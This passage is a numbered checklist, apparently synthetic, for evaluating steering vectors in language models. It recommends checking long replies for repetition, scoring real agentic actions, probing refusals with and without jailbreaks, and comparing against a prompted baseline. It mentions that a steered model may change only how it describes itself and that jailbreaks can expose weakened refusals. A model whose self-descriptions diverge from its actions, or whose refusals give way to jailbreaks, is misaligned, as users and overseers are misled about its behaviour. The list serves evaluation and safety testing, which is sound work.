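8. Let the model write complete replies in long conversations, and count the ones that repeat themselves or never end. Vectors that change only answer letters fail this test, as do those that make the text collapse.
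9. Give the model the task it will do in use, with real choices and tools, and score its actions. This catches a vector that has changed only how the model describes itself.
10. Send harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, even if the vector has nothing to do with safety. Plain requests alone can miss a weakened refusal.
11. Run the same tests on an unsteered model with a well-written prompt. If the prompt does as well, the vector adds risk for no benefit.
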